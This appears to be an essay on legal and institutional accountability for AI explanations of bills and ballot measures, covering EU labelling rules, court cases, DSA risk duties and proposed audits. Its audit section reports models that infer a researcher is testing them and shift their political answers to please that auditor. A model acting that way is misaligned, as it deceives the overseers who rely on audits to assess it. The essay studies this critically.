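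The communication scholar John Gastil and his colleagues studied the effects of the 2010 statements, including one on Measure 73, which proposed longer minimum sentences for repeat sex offenders and drunk drivers. In an online experiment, people who read the statement knew more about the measure and were less likely to support it. A telephone survey about the real election gave more mixed results.

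The experiment is good evidence that a page written by fellow citizens can inform people, but it is harder to tell why they changed their minds. The statement also showed that 21 of the 24 panellists opposed the measure, so some readers may have just followed the panel. Oregon's voters approved Measure 73 anyway, with about 57 percent. Only about half of the voters surveyed after the first few elections had heard of the review.

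The review depends on donations, and Oregon has held it for no more than two measures in any election. It also leaves the ballot label unchanged, so voters who never open the guide see only the official wording.

### Who checks what, and when

| Explanation | Who writes it | Who can object | How fast | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California ballot label | The attorney general, or sometimes the legislature | Any voter | In a short period before printing | New wording, but only in a clear case |
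| Missouri summary | The secretary of state or the legislature | Any citizen | Normally within 180 days, including appeals | Judges correct the faulty words |
| Swiss booklet | The government, with space for an initiative's sponsors | Any voter | Three years in the marriage-tax case | Annulment of the vote |
| British referendum question | The government, subject to Parliament | Voters and campaigners, by giving the Commission their views | About 12 weeks, before the vote | Public advice that Parliament can reject |
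| Oregon citizens' statement | A panel of randomly selected voters | Both campaigns, by arguing before the panel | Several days, before the vote | A second explanation in the voter guide |

Missouri lets private citizens challenge a summary in court but not defend one. Hanshaw reports that when the mother of a disabled student tried to defend Hoskins's wording on another education initiative, the appeals court ruled that this was the secretary's job. The rule keeps lawsuits short, but a reader who was happy with the original text has no say if the secretary abandons it.

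Someone also has to be willing to sue. The Missouri cases had organised campaigns and experienced lawyers behind them, and the Realtors' association that opposed Amendment 5 had millions of dollars to spend. A county sales tax may have no organised opponents. Measures like that get the least scrutiny from courts and review panels, although wording seems to matter most for them.

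## Which laws make someone answerable for an AI explanation

Missouri's judges can correct a misleading ballot summary because state law requires an impartial one and names the official who must write it. Few AI explanations come under a law like that. Suppose the German parliament is debating a bill that would raise the limit on yearly rent increases from 2 to 3 percent, and a language model summarises it as "The bill caps yearly rent increases at 3 percent." The summary is true, but a tenant who doesn't know today's limit will probably take it for good news.

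Who has to answer for this sentence depends on whether the housing ministry publishes it on its website, a search engine shows it above its results, or a chatbot gives it to a tenant who asks about the bill.

### A label for AI-written text

Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, applies to deployers that use AI to generate or alter a text and publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They must disclose that the text is AI-generated or altered, unless it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The current wording is on the European Commission's *Article 50* page.

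The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reported. The amendments postponed obligations for high-risk AI systems but not the labelling of public-interest texts. For labelling, they gave extra time only for machine-readable marks, which let software recognise AI output. Developers of existing systems had until 2 December to add these marks.

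Under the guidelines on Article 50 that the European Commission (2026) issued in July, a text counts as published if a fairly large, open-ended group of unrelated readers can see it. Politics and public administration are matters of public interest, so a ministry's web page about the rent bill qualifies. The ministry can't avoid the duty by hiring a contractor, because an organisation remains the deployer when others run the system on its behalf and under its control, according to the Commission's answers to common questions.

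Chatbot answers generally fall outside the labelling rule. One of the guidelines' examples of unpublished text is a chatbot's news summary that only the person who asked for it can see. Thousands of tenants could therefore receive nearly the same sentence about the rent bill, and it would still count as unpublished. A search engine's summary is harder to classify, because the company may generate it for a single search or store it and show it to many people. A separate part of Article 50 requires chatbot companies to make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

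The ministry can leave off the label if an official with relevant knowledge reviews the substance of the page, which means checking the facts at a minimum. Correcting the spelling or having a second AI system check the text is not enough. If a model rewrites the page after the official has approved it, the exception no longer applies. The ministry must also make it easy to find out who is responsible for the page and how to contact them.

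If an official looks up the figure of 3 percent, finds it in the rent bill and approves the page, the ministry can publish the sentence without a label and without mentioning that today's limit is 2 percent. A good reviewer would notice the omission, but the exception does not require a balanced text. A label wouldn't help much, since tenants would learn from it that AI wrote the sentence but not what the limit is now.

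Companies that break Article 50 can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own public authorities, so a ministry may face a small fine or none. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the national authority.

### Registers of government tools

Britain asks its public bodies to describe their AI tools instead of labelling individual texts. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a department publishes a record of what a tool does, who is responsible for it, who supplied it, what data it uses and how staff supervise it. The government introduced the standard in 2021 and made it mandatory for central departments in 2024. Consult, the tool that sorted replies to the water review, has such a record.

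The standard covers tools that interact directly with the public, so a department would need a record for a chatbot that explained bills. It would probably not need one if an official used a general chatbot to draft a web page. The duty comes from government policy rather than statute, and departments were slow to publish records at first. Even a complete record describes the tool and not its answers, so a reader could learn which company supplied a chatbot but not whether it tends to leave out current law.

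Laws in several other countries focus on automated decisions. Canadian federal departments must publish an impact assessment before they use a system to make or support an administrative decision, such as one about a benefit. French law requires larger public bodies to publish the main rules behind algorithms they use for decisions about individuals. An AI explanation of a bill is not a decision about anyone, so neither duty applies to it.

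Britain's professional guidance for government communicators is older than these registers and more relevant to framing. It requires their work to be objective and explanatory, not biased or polemical, and that should also apply to text a model drafted. But departments mostly check their own compliance, and a press officer who thinks 3 percent is a generous limit may see nothing biased about the sentence.

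### Air Canada's chatbot

A company that puts a chatbot on its website can be liable for what the chatbot tells customers. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, but linked to a page where the airline stated that it would not reduce a fare after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused him a refund.

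Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called the claim "remarkable" and rejected it. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

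*Moffatt* does not bind other courts, but its reasoning makes it hard for any deployer to argue that nobody is responsible for an answer because a machine wrote it. Negligent misrepresentation, the legal ground in the case, covers misleading statements as well as untrue ones, so it could in principle cover a half-truth. However, the person suing must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that they reasonably relied on the statement and that they suffered a loss. Moffatt could show his loss from the price of his tickets, but a tenant who supported the rent bill because of one sentence has no similar proof of loss.

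A German ministry could face a similar claim. German courts expect an official's answer to an individual inquiry to be correct, clear and complete, and the state may have to compensate someone who loses money by relying on an answer that falls short. That could help a tenant who asked a ministry's chatbot how much the landlord may charge now and overpaid because of the answer, but not one who only asked whether the proposed law was a good idea.

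### The Munich ruling on Google's summaries

Unlike Moffatt, a customer who had trusted the answer, the people suing Google in Munich were the subject of the answer. In January 2026, someone searched for the German publisher Verlagshaus24 together with the German word for "scam", which Google's search box had suggested adding. The AI Overview, Google's summary above the search results, began with "yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious business practices, such as luring customers into unwanted subscriptions and often changing its name.

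The publisher and a related company complained in early February. Google replied that it could not handle complaints sent to the address they had used and referred them to an online form. After they filled it in, Google asked for more information. By then, the Overview had connected them with businesses they had nothing to do with, a connection that appeared on none of the linked pages.

On 28 May the Munich Regional Court I granted most of what the publishers had asked for. Its judgment, LG München I (2026), is an interim injunction that forbids Google to repeat the claims and threatens fines of up to 250,000 euros per violation. German courts had long treated search engines leniently. An operator normally had to act only after someone pointed out an obvious violation on a page it linked to. PPC Land identifies three reasons why the Munich judges did not extend this protection to AI Overviews:

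- The Overview answered in its own words and with its own structure, whereas a list of results points to other people's pages.
- It contained claims that appeared in none of the sources.
- The publishers would otherwise have had no effective remedy, since they could not sue the linked websites for claims those websites had never made.

The last reason seems the strongest, because it applies whenever a model invents something about a real person or company.

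Google argued that the links show users where an Overview comes from, and that users know they should check AI answers. The judges replied that people are normally liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with further research. They compared the Overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without opening the paper. They added that if users had to check every link, the summary would lose much of the usefulness Google claims for it.

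The judges came close to describing framing when they wrote that an Overview structures and weighs information by a system that users cannot readily see, and so channels the answer. But they made this point to distinguish the Overview from ordinary search results, and they did not object to the weighting itself. They explained that when a factual claim damages a reputation, its lawfulness depends largely on whether it is true.

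If Google's Overview contained the sentence about the rent bill, the same reasoning would make Google its author. The tenant would still have no case, because the sentence is true and the ruling protects the reputations of people and companies. A false sentence, such as "The bill caps rent increases at 4 percent", wouldn't give the tenant a case either, because it defames nobody.

In the Oxford law blog post *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) says the court applied a highly unusual theory of liability to an ordinary falsehood. The theory may not last, because the ruling is preliminary and Google announced in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

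### Risks to civic discourse

The EU's Digital Services Act is better suited to framing in one respect, because it covers the combined effects of a service and not just single statements. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which *Explaining systemic risk* (Rijo, 2026) describes as risks arising from how a service is built and used. Article 34 includes negative effects on civic discourse and elections among these risks. These companies must have independent auditors check their compliance every year, and violations can lead to fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide revenue, according to Search Engine Journal.

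Google Search has had these duties since 2023. On 31 August 2026 the Commission also designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Hajdari (2026) reported that this was a first for an AI chatbot. ChatGPT's search function had about 159 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

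It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission calls the chatbot a hybrid service because it does not search the web for every answer. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging. They see a case for treating ChatGPT's chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If that argument fails, the Act could cover an answer about the rent bill only when the model searches the web, and the tenant might not notice whether it did.

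OpenAI will also write its own risk assessment. It could conclude that omitting current law from summaries is not a serious risk to civic discourse, and an auditor would need a reason to disagree. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the published assessments and audits as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand, so outsiders will have trouble checking them. Scott and Jahangir have put the reports into a searchable library that people can question through an AI assistant.

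Besides reading the reports, approved researchers can request a company's internal data to study systemic risks, and other researchers have a right to data that is already public on the service. AlgorithmWatch is using this access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking visitors away from news sites. A study of how ChatGPT explains bills could use the same right and might persuade the Commission that there is a systemic problem, but the tenant who received the misleading sentence cannot use the risk rules to demand a better one.

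### Free speech in the United States

An American law requiring chatbots to be balanced, for example by giving both sides of every ballot measure, would probably fail because the First Amendment limits how far the government can control private speech. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies remove or rank posts. The Court sent the cases back to the lower courts, but the majority wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance "its own vision of ideological balance".

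Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answer is protected speech. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that protection might be weaker if a company leaves its choices to an AI system. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as speech. Developers have a reasonable reply, at least on political topics, because OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to follow rules on disagreement that resemble a newspaper's editorial policy.

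Even false explanations of a ballot measure can have constitutional protection. Minnesota once made it a crime to spread false claims about a ballot question knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. A federal appeals court struck down the law in *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), partly because opponents could answer false claims with their own speech. If a state cannot punish such claims, it can hardly punish a true explanation for what it emphasizes. But the court's reasoning fits campaign leaflets better than chatbots, because opponents of a measure cannot answer an explanation they never see.

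Defamation law applies to AI companies, but a Georgia court was more lenient than the Munich judges. In 2025 it dismissed a claim by the radio host Mark Walters over a ChatGPT answer that falsely accused him of embezzlement, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings that it could make mistakes.

American governments have more freedom over their own words and purchases. They can require officials to describe a measure impartially, and the federal neutrality rules for purchased AI rely on the government being the customer. A law requiring disclosure that AI wrote a text would also be easier to defend than one requiring balance, since courts have often accepted requirements to state plain facts in commercial messages.

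### True sentences that mislead

The table shows who could be answerable in Germany for three different faults in an explanation of the rent bill.

| Publisher | It does not disclose the use of AI | It gives a false limit | It is true but omits today's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | The ministry, unless it reviewed the text and took responsibility | The state, if someone who asked lost money by relying on the answer | Usually nobody, though an incomplete answer to an individual could lead to the same claim |
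| Search engine | Unclear for a summary written for one search | Usually nobody, unless the error also harms someone's reputation | Nobody for a single answer; a very large service must assess wider effects |
| Chatbot company | The company, if users may not realise they are dealing with AI | Usually nobody, with the same exception | Nobody for a single answer; OpenAI must assess wider effects from January 2027 |

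EU consumer law does cover half-truths. It treats a commercial message as misleading, even if every fact in it is correct, when its overall presentation is likely to deceive people into a purchase they would not otherwise have made. An electricity company could be breaking the law if it advertises "price rises capped at 3 percent" to customers whose contracts already cap them at 2. The sentence about the rent bill misleads tenants in the same way, but this law doesn't apply to it because the ministry isn't selling them anything.

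German courts can also treat an incomplete report as false. In 2005 the Federal Court of Justice, the highest civil court, did so for reports that deliberately leave out a fact that would have given readers a different impression. But the rule protects whoever the report is about, and it is hard to show that an omission was deliberate when no person wrote the sentence.

Such rules would be easy to extend to some omissions in explanations of laws and very hard to extend to others. Tenants on both sides of the debate would probably agree that they need to know the current limit, but they would disagree about whether the sentence should also mention that higher rents might encourage landlords to build more homes. A judge who had to settle that disagreement would be taking a position on the bill.

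## Ways to hold AI explanations to account

A county can do a lot about framing without asking a judge to decide what is fair. It can show readers the source of each sentence, let both campaigns publish their own statements beside the explanation, or test the wording on residents before the vote. Researchers and public bodies have proposed most of these mechanisms separately, often for purposes other than explaining laws. Suppose the county whose half-cent sales tax is expiring publishes a short AI explanation of the tax measure and also runs a chatbot that answers questions about it.

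### Links from each sentence to the official text

*Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022), an Administrative Conference of the United States recommendation that drew on Blank and Osofsky's work, advises agencies to give users access, where possible, to the statutes, rules and court decisions behind an automated answer. The county could go further and attach the relevant passage of the measure to every sentence of the explanation. A reader who wondered about "keeps the sales tax at its current rate" would then see that half a point of that rate is due to expire.

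People who use such links seem to like them. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes an AI tool that answers policy questions from World Bank reports and cites the page for each claim. The users interviewed reported no mismatches between claims and pages, and preferred these citations to the "link dumps" of general chatbots. But people rarely open the links in AI answers. In March 2025, Google users who saw an AI summary clicked a link inside it in 1 percent of visits, according to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) describes 12 students who rarely opened the references even when asked to judge the accuracy of chatbots' answers.

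Links can also do harm. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), an experiment with 4,927 Americans, found that references made people trust AI answers more, whether or not the links were valid. A slanted explanation with a link after every sentence could therefore be more convincing than one without links.

One way to make an explanation easier to check is to print the passage it cites instead of only linking to it, as people interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) suggested. The county should also check its links before publishing them. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of AI-written legal research in China, checks whether each cited source exists, whether the text describes it faithfully, including its conditions and exceptions, and whether it supports the particular claim. An explanation would fail the third check if it said that the tax "will repair 40 miles of road"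 but linked to a real clause that merely allows the county to spend the money on roads.

No link can expose a provision that the explanation never mentions. Software could use the same links to list the sections that no sentence in the explanation cites. If the explanation left out the ten-year term, the section that sets the term would appear on that list.

### Published prompts, sources and changes

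Whoever runs a chatbot can publish its instructions, the sources it uses and a dated record of changes. This exposes deliberate framing, such as an instruction to always compare a tax measure with today's tax rate. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) recommends a searchable public archive that explains each update to an agency's tool.

Grok provides the best evidence that outsiders read such material. Fortune (2025) reports that users spotted the instruction protecting Elon Musk and Donald Trump because xAI had left the prompt visible. After the unauthorised change in May 2025, xAI also promised to stop employees from editing prompts without review, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

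A published list of sources can mislead readers about where a chatbot's answers come from. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) tested a prompt that gave a model a list of trusted websites. Only 21 percent of the model's 1,183 citations were to sites on the list, compared with 12 percent when the researchers removed the list. The county should publish a list of the pages its chatbot actually cites, with a count for each.

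The political theorist Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that disclosure mostly empowers the experts who can interpret it, many of whom work for the companies that build these systems. Citizens then depend on those experts as well as on the government. Pamuk is writing about algorithms that help decide, for example, which children may be at risk at home, where disclosure means pages of statistical detail. A system prompt is written in ordinary language, so a campaign volunteer can read it, although its effects are hard to predict.

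Pamuk wants officials to justify a system publicly, by standards that citizens have decided through politics. The county, for example, could publish a short statement of why the explanation uses today's rate as its comparison. Residents who disagreed could then dispute a specific reason without needing technical knowledge.

### An editor with a name

A ministry can skip the EU's AI label if its text goes through editorial review, but that review does not require anyone to explain their choices. A new suggestion is to make the editor sign a note stating what the explanation compares the measure with, which provisions it leaves out, and why. The note would reveal choices that readers cannot see in the finished text.

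The editor has to know the subject. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compared models' reasoning about Romanian bills with the official statements of reasons. It recommends pairing models with human checks, but warns that a reviewer who doesn't know the field is more likely to miss an invented claim, which is then more likely to influence a legislator who has no time to check it.

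Even a knowledgeable editor may approve things too quickly, as reviewers of the British government's Consult tool may have done. The three questions help a little, because an editor has to look at the measure to say what an explanation leaves out. But no editor can read every chatbot answer, so the county could have its editor approve one standard explanation and instruct the chatbot to begin with it whenever someone asks what the measure does.

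### Statements from both sides

Printed voter guides have long carried arguments for and against a measure, and in California any voter can submit an argument about a county measure. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for chatbots, called "reasonable pluralism", which means presenting all reasonable viewpoints. But a chatbot usually writes both sides' arguments, so it also decides what each side's best argument is. If the campaigns wrote and signed their own statements, voters could see what the county's summary had played down. The signatures would also help because endorsements can reduce the influence of wording.

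Giving each side equal space can mislead readers when the facts favour one side, a problem Fisher and colleagues call "both-sidesism". Suppose opponents wrongly write that the measure raises the sales tax to 9 percent. If the county prints this next to a supporter's correct figure, readers may conclude that the rate is a matter of opinion. The county should state the facts in its own explanation, even when they favour one side, correct false figures where they appear, and leave the campaigns to argue about whether better roads are worth the money.

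Many local measures have no organised opposition, and a page that left the opposing side blank would be worse than no page. The county could advertise for a volunteer to write the case against, or ask an analyst from outside the county government to do it.

### Testing how readers judge an explanation

British officials already test referendum questions on the public, and ACUS recommends periodic user testing of automated guidance. The county could test its explanation for slant by adapting the Polarization Research Lab's reader ratings. Those ratings improved, especially among Republicans, when models were told to be neutral.

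Suppose supporters and opponents of the tax rate the explanation from −1 (strongly slanted against the tax) to 1 (strongly slanted in favour). Supporters give it −0.2 on average and opponents +0.4. People tend to think that a text is biased against their own side, so each rating combines the text's tilt with the reader's suspicion:

supporters' rating = tilt − supporters' suspicion

opponents' rating = tilt + opponents' suspicion

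If both groups are equally suspicious, their suspicion cancels out in the average. The estimated tilt is then (−0.2 + 0.4) ÷ 2, or +0.1, slightly in favour of the tax. The gap of 0.6 between the groups comes from the readers' suspicion, with each group contributing 0.3.

It is a strong assumption that supporters and opponents are equally suspicious. If supporters' suspicion were 0.1 and opponents' 0.5, the same two ratings would mean a tilt of −0.1, a slight slant against the tax. A campaign that spent weeks accusing the county of bias could easily create such a difference. The county must also give the two groups equal weight. With 300 supporters and 100 opponents, a simple average of all 400 people's ratings would be −0.05.

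Comparing two drafts is more reliable than scoring one, because one group of readers may be more suspicious than the other, which would skew a single score. If the same people rate a second draft and the average falls from +0.1 to 0, the tilt has probably fallen by 0.1, as long as neither group's suspicion has changed. But both groups might rate an explanation as fair because they don't notice that it never mentions the ten-year term, so the test should also include a question about how long the tax would last.

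### Testing whether it changes votes

Readers are also poor judges of what influences them. *First Impressions* (2026) studied AI summaries shown with user reviews and found that the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants said they were. Many participants were sceptical of the summaries but followed them anyway. A randomised trial avoids this problem because it compares people's choices instead of relying on their own accounts of what influenced them.

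The county could copy a trial from *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,004 people saw mock search results about debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, and others had one that stressed either benefits or harms. Both kinds of summary moved people's attitudes in the direction they stressed, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries about harms also lowered support for related policies, while those about benefits had no detectable effect on it.

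In the county's version, half of the participants would read that the measure "keeps" the sales tax at 8.5 percent, and the other half that it "raises" next year's tax from 8 to 8.5 percent. The rest of the text would be identical, and everybody would then say how they would vote. A standard formula gives the number of people needed:

people per group = 7.85 × [*p* × (1 − *p*) + *q* × (1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

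Here *p* and *q* are the shares of each group who support the tax. The number 7.85 is set so that the trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (its *power*) and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none. To detect a shift from 50 to 55 percent, the county would need 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0025, or 1,562 people per group. Allowing for a few dropouts, it would need about 1,600 per group, or 3,200 in total.

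| Shift from 50 percent | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 400 |
| 5 points | about 1,600 |
| 1 point | about 39,000 |

A county could therefore detect a large framing effect but not the 1-point effect that might decide a close vote, so a trial that finds no difference would not rule out a small effect. If it does find one, the result would show that the choice of sentence matters, but not which sentence is fair. The county could then print both comparisons.

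If one group in a trial reads the explanation and the other reads nothing, a difference in their votes might reflect what the first group learned rather than how the explanation was framed. A county that wanted the tax to pass could also misuse the trial by printing whichever sentence won more support. To prevent that, the county should announce the trial in advance and publish the results for every version it tested.

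The county can use these tests without drafting with AI, but AI makes them more useful because a model can produce ten alternative drafts in a minute. Software could also do some of the screening by giving each section of the measure a score like the one Cunningham and colleagues gave each speaker. The scores would show which sections the drafts tend to drop.

### Outside audits

A test before release can cover a fixed text, but a chatbot's answers keep changing. Kuenzler and Schmid (2025), in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, point out that the AI Act's checks on bias are strongest before a model goes on sale and that the Act leaves later corrections mostly to the developer. US federal purchasing rules have a similar weakness. The legal publication Lawfare objects that the White House guidance, Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI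 Principles* (2025), lets suppliers evaluate their own performance and in effect exempts existing contracts. The Department of Energy (2026) has passed on the guidance's principles in a letter about its own purchasing.

Universities and nonprofits could do this work instead, as the Polarization Research Lab does with its public dashboard. Their audits can reveal patterns that no single reader would notice, such as a model that nearly always mentions a tax before the services it pays for. For official texts, they could repeat the Swiss referendum test in other countries, as Barmettler suggests. Auditors who use a model to judge the answers should use several. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of two online encyclopedias, found that the choice of AI judge materially affected the results.

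A harder problem is that an auditor may not get the answers that voters get. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party. When the prompts gave no information about the person asking, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' views on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. That share fell to between 14 and 43 percent when the person claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to between 85 and 93 percent when the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

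The models seem to have inferred who was testing them. When asked to describe the person behind the standard questions, they nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic, and 75 percent of the time they predicted that this person would want the Democratic answer. Models do not always accurately report why they answer as they do, but a published slant score may partly reflect how a model answers researchers.

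Explanations of a law are harder to audit when a chatbot tailors them to each user. Kuenzler gives the example of a chatbot that tells an environmental activist that a new climate law does not go far enough, and tells a business owner that it is expensive to comply with. Both criticisms can be accurate. An auditor would miss them unless they posed as an activist or a business owner.

Auditors can test how AI answers many kinds of users, though not every possible one. For the county tax, they could pose as six kinds of voter, ask in five wordings and two languages, and repeat each question ten times. Software can collect the resulting 600 answers in an afternoon. Auditors could then check whether the AI told all six kinds of voter about the ten-year term, even if the rest of the answer differed.

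Auditors also need real answers from the live service. In the study of trusted websites, the live version cited sources that leaned to the right and never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster. In a test with the same questions and a nearly identical prompt, the same model cited politically neutral sources and regularly cited RÚV. The answer format or the few days between the runs may have caused the difference, but an audit based on the test alone would have cleared the live service. Volunteers could give auditors the dated records that ACUS wants users to receive, with personal details removed.

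### A fast right to a correction

ACUS wants users to be able to report errors, but it does not say how soon an agency must reply. Courts like Missouri's can order better wording, but they take months. A new procedure for AI explanations on government websites could combine the two. Any resident could complain online, and the county would have three working days to answer. If the resident was still dissatisfied, a neutral office such as the state's legislative analyst would decide within a week. Each correction would go into the published record of changes.

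Campaigns would try to exploit the complaint process, for example by filing hundreds of complaints about tone and then announcing that the county's explanation was "under investigation". The office could limit this by accepting only complaints that quote a sentence and identify what is wrong with it, such as a missing provision or a one-sided comparison. It could also publish one answer to identical complaints.

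A week is still a long time when thousands of people might consult the chatbot in the last days before a vote. While a complaint is open, the county could have the chatbot show the objection with the disputed sentence.

The First Amendment would probably prevent American governments from imposing this procedure on private chatbots. Companies could still offer it voluntarily. The publishers who sued Google in Munich might never have gone to court if their first complaint had reached someone who could act on it.

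### Panels of citizens

Kuenzler and Schmid want users to have a say throughout a model's life, from the choice of training data to the evaluation of its answers. To review an AI explanation, a county could convene a panel like those in Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review. Twenty-four residents would question both campaigns, then list anything voters need to know that the explanation leaves out. This is a good way to deal with emphasis, because the residents can argue about what matters to voters, which the official text doesn't settle.

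Organisers can steer such a panel by choosing the experts it hears or the questions it discusses. A random draw can also produce a lopsided panel. If a county is evenly divided over a tax and officials draw 24 names at random, at least 16 will be on the same side about 15 percent of the time. Officials should therefore balance the panel by opinion on the measure as well as by age and party. Each campaign should choose the same number of witnesses, and a minority of the panel should be able to publish its own list.

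Unlike Oregon's panels, this one should not print how many of its members support the measure, because it is meant to improve the explanation, not to add a recommendation.

### Competition between explainers

Kuenzler and Schmid doubt that rules about content can remove subtle bias, because governments may use those rules to promote their own views. They would rather make it easier for new AI companies to enter the market and give users more influence over the products. Fisher and colleagues call the same idea "neutrality through diversity" and draw an analogy with newspapers, which may each be slanted but can be compared by a reader. A second explanation can expose almost any framing choice in the first, because the differences between them show where somebody had to choose.

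This works only if the explanations differ. Suppose each of three chatbots has a 30 percent chance of leaving out the ten-year term. If their omissions are independent, the chance that all three leave it out is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent. If they learned from similar text and always make the same omission, the chance remains 30 percent. Models from different companies and countries tend to resemble one another politically, so the real figure could be closer to 30 percent than to 2.7 percent.

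Readers also have to compare explanations from different chatbots, but many will ask only one, and others will choose one that agrees with them. *AI's Political Architecture* warns that a market of models with different opinions could become either a healthy ecosystem or a set of media controlled by billionaires. More companies would not prevent the second outcome if they all depended on the same few underlying models.

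Governments can help without judging anyone's politics. They can publish every bill, ballot measure and plan in a format that software can read, together with current law and the official cost estimates. A small nonprofit could then build its own explainer cheaply. A county could also display explanations from three independent providers side by side and mark the facts that appear in only one.

### If neutrality is impossible

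Fisher and colleagues argue that no explanation can be neutral, which might make all this effort seem misguided. They write that the middle of the political spectrum is itself a position, and that saying nothing favours whoever is already stronger. Even stating a plain fact can favour one side. If someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the model replies that schools currently get 30 percent, the reader may take this as approval of the current figure. The phrase "keeps the sales tax at its current rate" has the same problem.

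*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) notes that the philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutral procedures, neutral aims and neutral effects, and thought neutral effects were impossible. The county cannot promise that its explanation will have a neutral effect on the vote, since informing people changes some of their minds. But it can promise a neutral procedure, used for every measure whether or not the county's leaders support it, and outsiders can check whether it has kept that promise.

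The philosopher Joseph Raz observed that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and Fisher and colleagues build their proposals on that. Both worked tests above only require judging degrees of neutrality. A tester can find that one draft is less slanted than another without knowing what a perfectly neutral draft would look like.

Another response is to disclose the slant that remains. Fisher and colleagues propose a "Political Nutrition Label" that would list a model's leanings on different kinds of issues, with separate labels for different countries. Such a label could help a county choose a supplier, but it would probably protect voters less. In experiments reported in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Pan and colleagues, 2024), biased models influenced even people from the opposing party, and knowing more about AI was only weakly associated with resisting them.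 Grok's very different results on different tests suggest that a label's score could also be wrong for a particular measure.

### A scheme for governments, platforms and developers

A government doesn't need to use every mechanism for every text. If a web page about an existing parking rule is slightly slanted, officials can fix it next month, but a vote is very hard to repeat, and Switzerland needed three years to annul one. The scheme below combines the proposals above in a new way, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Each row adds to the rows above it. "Platform" means a search engine, social network or other company that offers AI explanations to the public.

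| Official text | Government | Platform | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law already in force | Quote the relevant passage beside each sentence, accept error reports and give users a dated record | Show which pages an answer used | Publish the system prompt and a dated list of changes |
| A bill or plan open for comment | Name an editor, state the comparison and the omissions, and print a statement from each side | Use the official text itself, and link to both sides' statements | Test summaries of long official texts for missing sections, and publish the results |
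| A measure on the next ballot | Test the explanation on readers, convene a panel for major measures, and decide complaints within days | Give every voter the same opening answer, and let outside auditors sample live answers | Let auditors test many kinds of user, and announce any change of model before the vote |
| The words on the ballot | Have an official write and sign them, subject to review by a court or neutral office | Reproduce them exactly, and mark any explanation as separate | Train models to quote them without rewording |

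An answer about someone's own taxes or benefits belongs near the bottom of the table, even though it concerns a law already in force, because the person may be about to sign a return or miss a deadline. The agency should have someone who knows the rule check the common cases and the rare exceptions.

The measures in the government column are the easiest to put into law, since a legislature can regulate what its own officials say. In the United States, the measures in the other two columns would have to depend mostly on voluntary commitments and on the conditions that governments attach to their purchases. The European Union has more legal options, because it could add the sampling of live answers to the duties it already imposes on very large search engines.

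Small counties would struggle to run the trials in the third row. A trial with 3,200 readers makes little sense in a county with 10,000 voters, where the clerk may work alone. A state agency could run the tests for all its counties at once. Most local tax measures resemble one another, so dozens of counties could use a single trial of "keeps" against "raises" to decide how to describe an expiring tax.
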